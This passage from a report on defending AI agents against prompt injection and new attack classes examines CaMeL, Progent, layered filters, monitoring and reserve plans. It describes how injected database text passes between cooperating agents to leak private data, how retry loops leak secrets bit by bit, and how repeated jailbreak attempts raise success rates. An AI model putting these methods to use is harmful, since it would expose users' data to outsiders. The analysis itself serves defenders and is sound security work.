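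CaMeL may interfere less with agents' work as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on industrial tasks that required several agents to cooperate. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Even 13.4 points is a large loss for many businesses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that isolating untrusted text makes it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources, which is often the reason for using an agent.

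#### Where the guarantees end

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that agents that are secure separately can be insecure when combined. They built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, all protected by CaMeL. A malicious instruction in the database could not redirect the agent that read it. But the coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider.

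This required no new primitive. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such team of agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) describes the same pattern in software that chains processing stages. Two correct stages can together form a weird machine that neither contains alone.

The repair gave agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data. Across the five models, the average success rate of planted attacks was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected separately, and zero with the new channels. The repair reduced task completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

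Garby and colleagues found other gaps at the edges of CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks what the loop reveals. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can disclose one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can disclose all of it. Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs about how information flows. An agent written in it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The proofs still allow a small leak, because whether a program finishes can reveal information.

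These test results are also weak evidence of how the designs would perform against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have evaluated most of these designs mainly on fixed sets of attacks, as they once did with detectors that later failed. They tested one design, Progent, which checks each action against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but they used a small model and only one adapted attack.

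All of these designs guard against harmful actions, and most assume that the user is honest. They offer little protection against a jailbreak in which the user wants the model to write something dangerous. In that case the text itself is the harm, and nobody has a precise rule that separates every dangerous answer from every safe one. Developers still need trained classifiers for this problem, so the assumption of a fixed set of attacks matters most here.

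### How long a system is exposed

If 0.2 new classes arrive a year, slightly below the estimate from the middle count, and each takes six months to repair, a system is exposed to an unrepaired class about 10 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5). The exact figure is 9.5 per cent, or 1 − exp(−0.1), because repairs sometimes overlap. That adds up to almost a year of exposure over ten years.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the rate of new classes and the repair time, but not on the defence's accuracy on known attacks. Raising that accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would prevent many ordinary attacks but leave the 10 per cent unchanged.

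| New classes per year | Repaired in 1 month | Repaired in 6 months | Repaired in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (strict count) | 0.7% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 8% | 39% | 86% |

Six months is optimistic for many of the classes in the historical record. By definition, a class in the strict or middle count needs a new kind of defence, which usually takes longer than a patch. It took about a decade of breaches to bring SQL injection under control. Fedora's developers approved shadow stacks as a default in 2026, 19 years after Shacham's paper. Exposure also begins when an attacker first has the method, which may be long before defenders hear of it.

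If only one new class in four affects a particular system, the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 a year and the exposure to about 2.5 per cent. A system may also be exposed without being attacked. Whether the remaining exposure is "rare enough to accept" depends on what an attacker could do while the system is exposed. Ten per cent may be tolerable for a chatbot that recommends films, but not for an agent that can move a company's money.

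### Whether the software record applies to AI

The rate in the calculation comes mostly from conventional software and hardware. The record for AI systems is much shorter. The middle count includes three attacks on them since 2006, or about 0.15 a year. That is close to the rate used above, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

There are good reasons to expect a higher rate. Language models accept almost any text, and many also accept images and sound, so defenders cannot specify all valid inputs as they might for a web form. Developers keep adding tools, memory and communication between agents, and each addition can create untested combinations. New platforms have led to bursts of discovery before, as the web did around 2000. AI also speeds up the search for attacks, as the HAWK result showed.

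The rate could be lower because AI also helps defenders search, and they can do so before anyone uses a product, as happened with HAWK. A company that hosts its own model can also update it for every customer at once, whereas owners of older software may leave it unpatched for years. Downloaded copies of models can't be updated this way. And despite the surge in AI-led searches during 2026, none of the software findings examined earlier qualified for the middle or strict count.

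A moderately higher rate seems the safer assumption for planning, since both the number of new platforms and the amount of searching have increased. Faster discovery does not have to increase exposure if repairs are also faster. If new classes arrived once a year and defenders repaired each within a month, a system would be exposed 8 per cent of the time, slightly less than in the original example. If repairs still took six months, it would be exposed 39 per cent of the time.

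The evidence on repair time is more worrying. Developers can retrain a model in days or weeks, which helps against variants of known attacks, but retraining has not eliminated any of the main classes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that adversarial examples were still an open problem after more than a decade of research. Prompt injection has lacked a complete fix since 2022. A system that relies on its model to resist either attack is exposed all the time, even if no new class appears. For such systems, limiting what a successful attack can do is more urgent than predicting the next class.

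### What each response assumes about novelty

Rapid retraining works only if someone notices a new attack and later attacks resemble it, and it comes too late for the first victims. It suits jailbreaks that change gradually, but the detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week still missed most jailbreaks produced by automated searches.

Layered safeguards depend on the layers failing for different reasons. If two filters each miss 5 per cent of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both. But if both filters are language models reading the same text, a new attack that fools one may well fool the other, in which case the second adds little. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model used to screen for injections is also open to injection. Combining a filter with limits on the agent's actions is safer, because tricking the model does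 not remove the limits.

Layers that block attacks only some of the time also protect less when attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had been independent, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99 per cent, so some attacks were evidently much harder than others.

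Monitoring lets defenders detect an attack they don't recognise by its effects. Slow logins led to the discovery of the XZ backdoor, although nobody was looking for it. David C recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers usually have to refine their methods and their failed attempts may give them away early. Monitoring works poorly when the first successful attack does irreversible damage, such as sending confidential files to an outsider.

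Reserve plans need the weakest assumption about new attacks, which is that some defence will eventually fail. The operator decides in advance which tools to disconnect, who has the authority to do it and what the system can still do without them. An email agent might fall back to drafting messages for a person to send. In the original example, disconnecting the vulnerable tools within two days of an attacker first having the method would cut exposure from about 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but service would be reduced for most of the six months until the repair.

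That result depends on detecting the attack quickly, so a reserve plan needs monitoring to trigger it. The plan does not need a complete list of possible attacks, which few organisations have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse of advanced AI as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An operator can instead list the agent's permissions, which is easier, and plan for the loss of each one.
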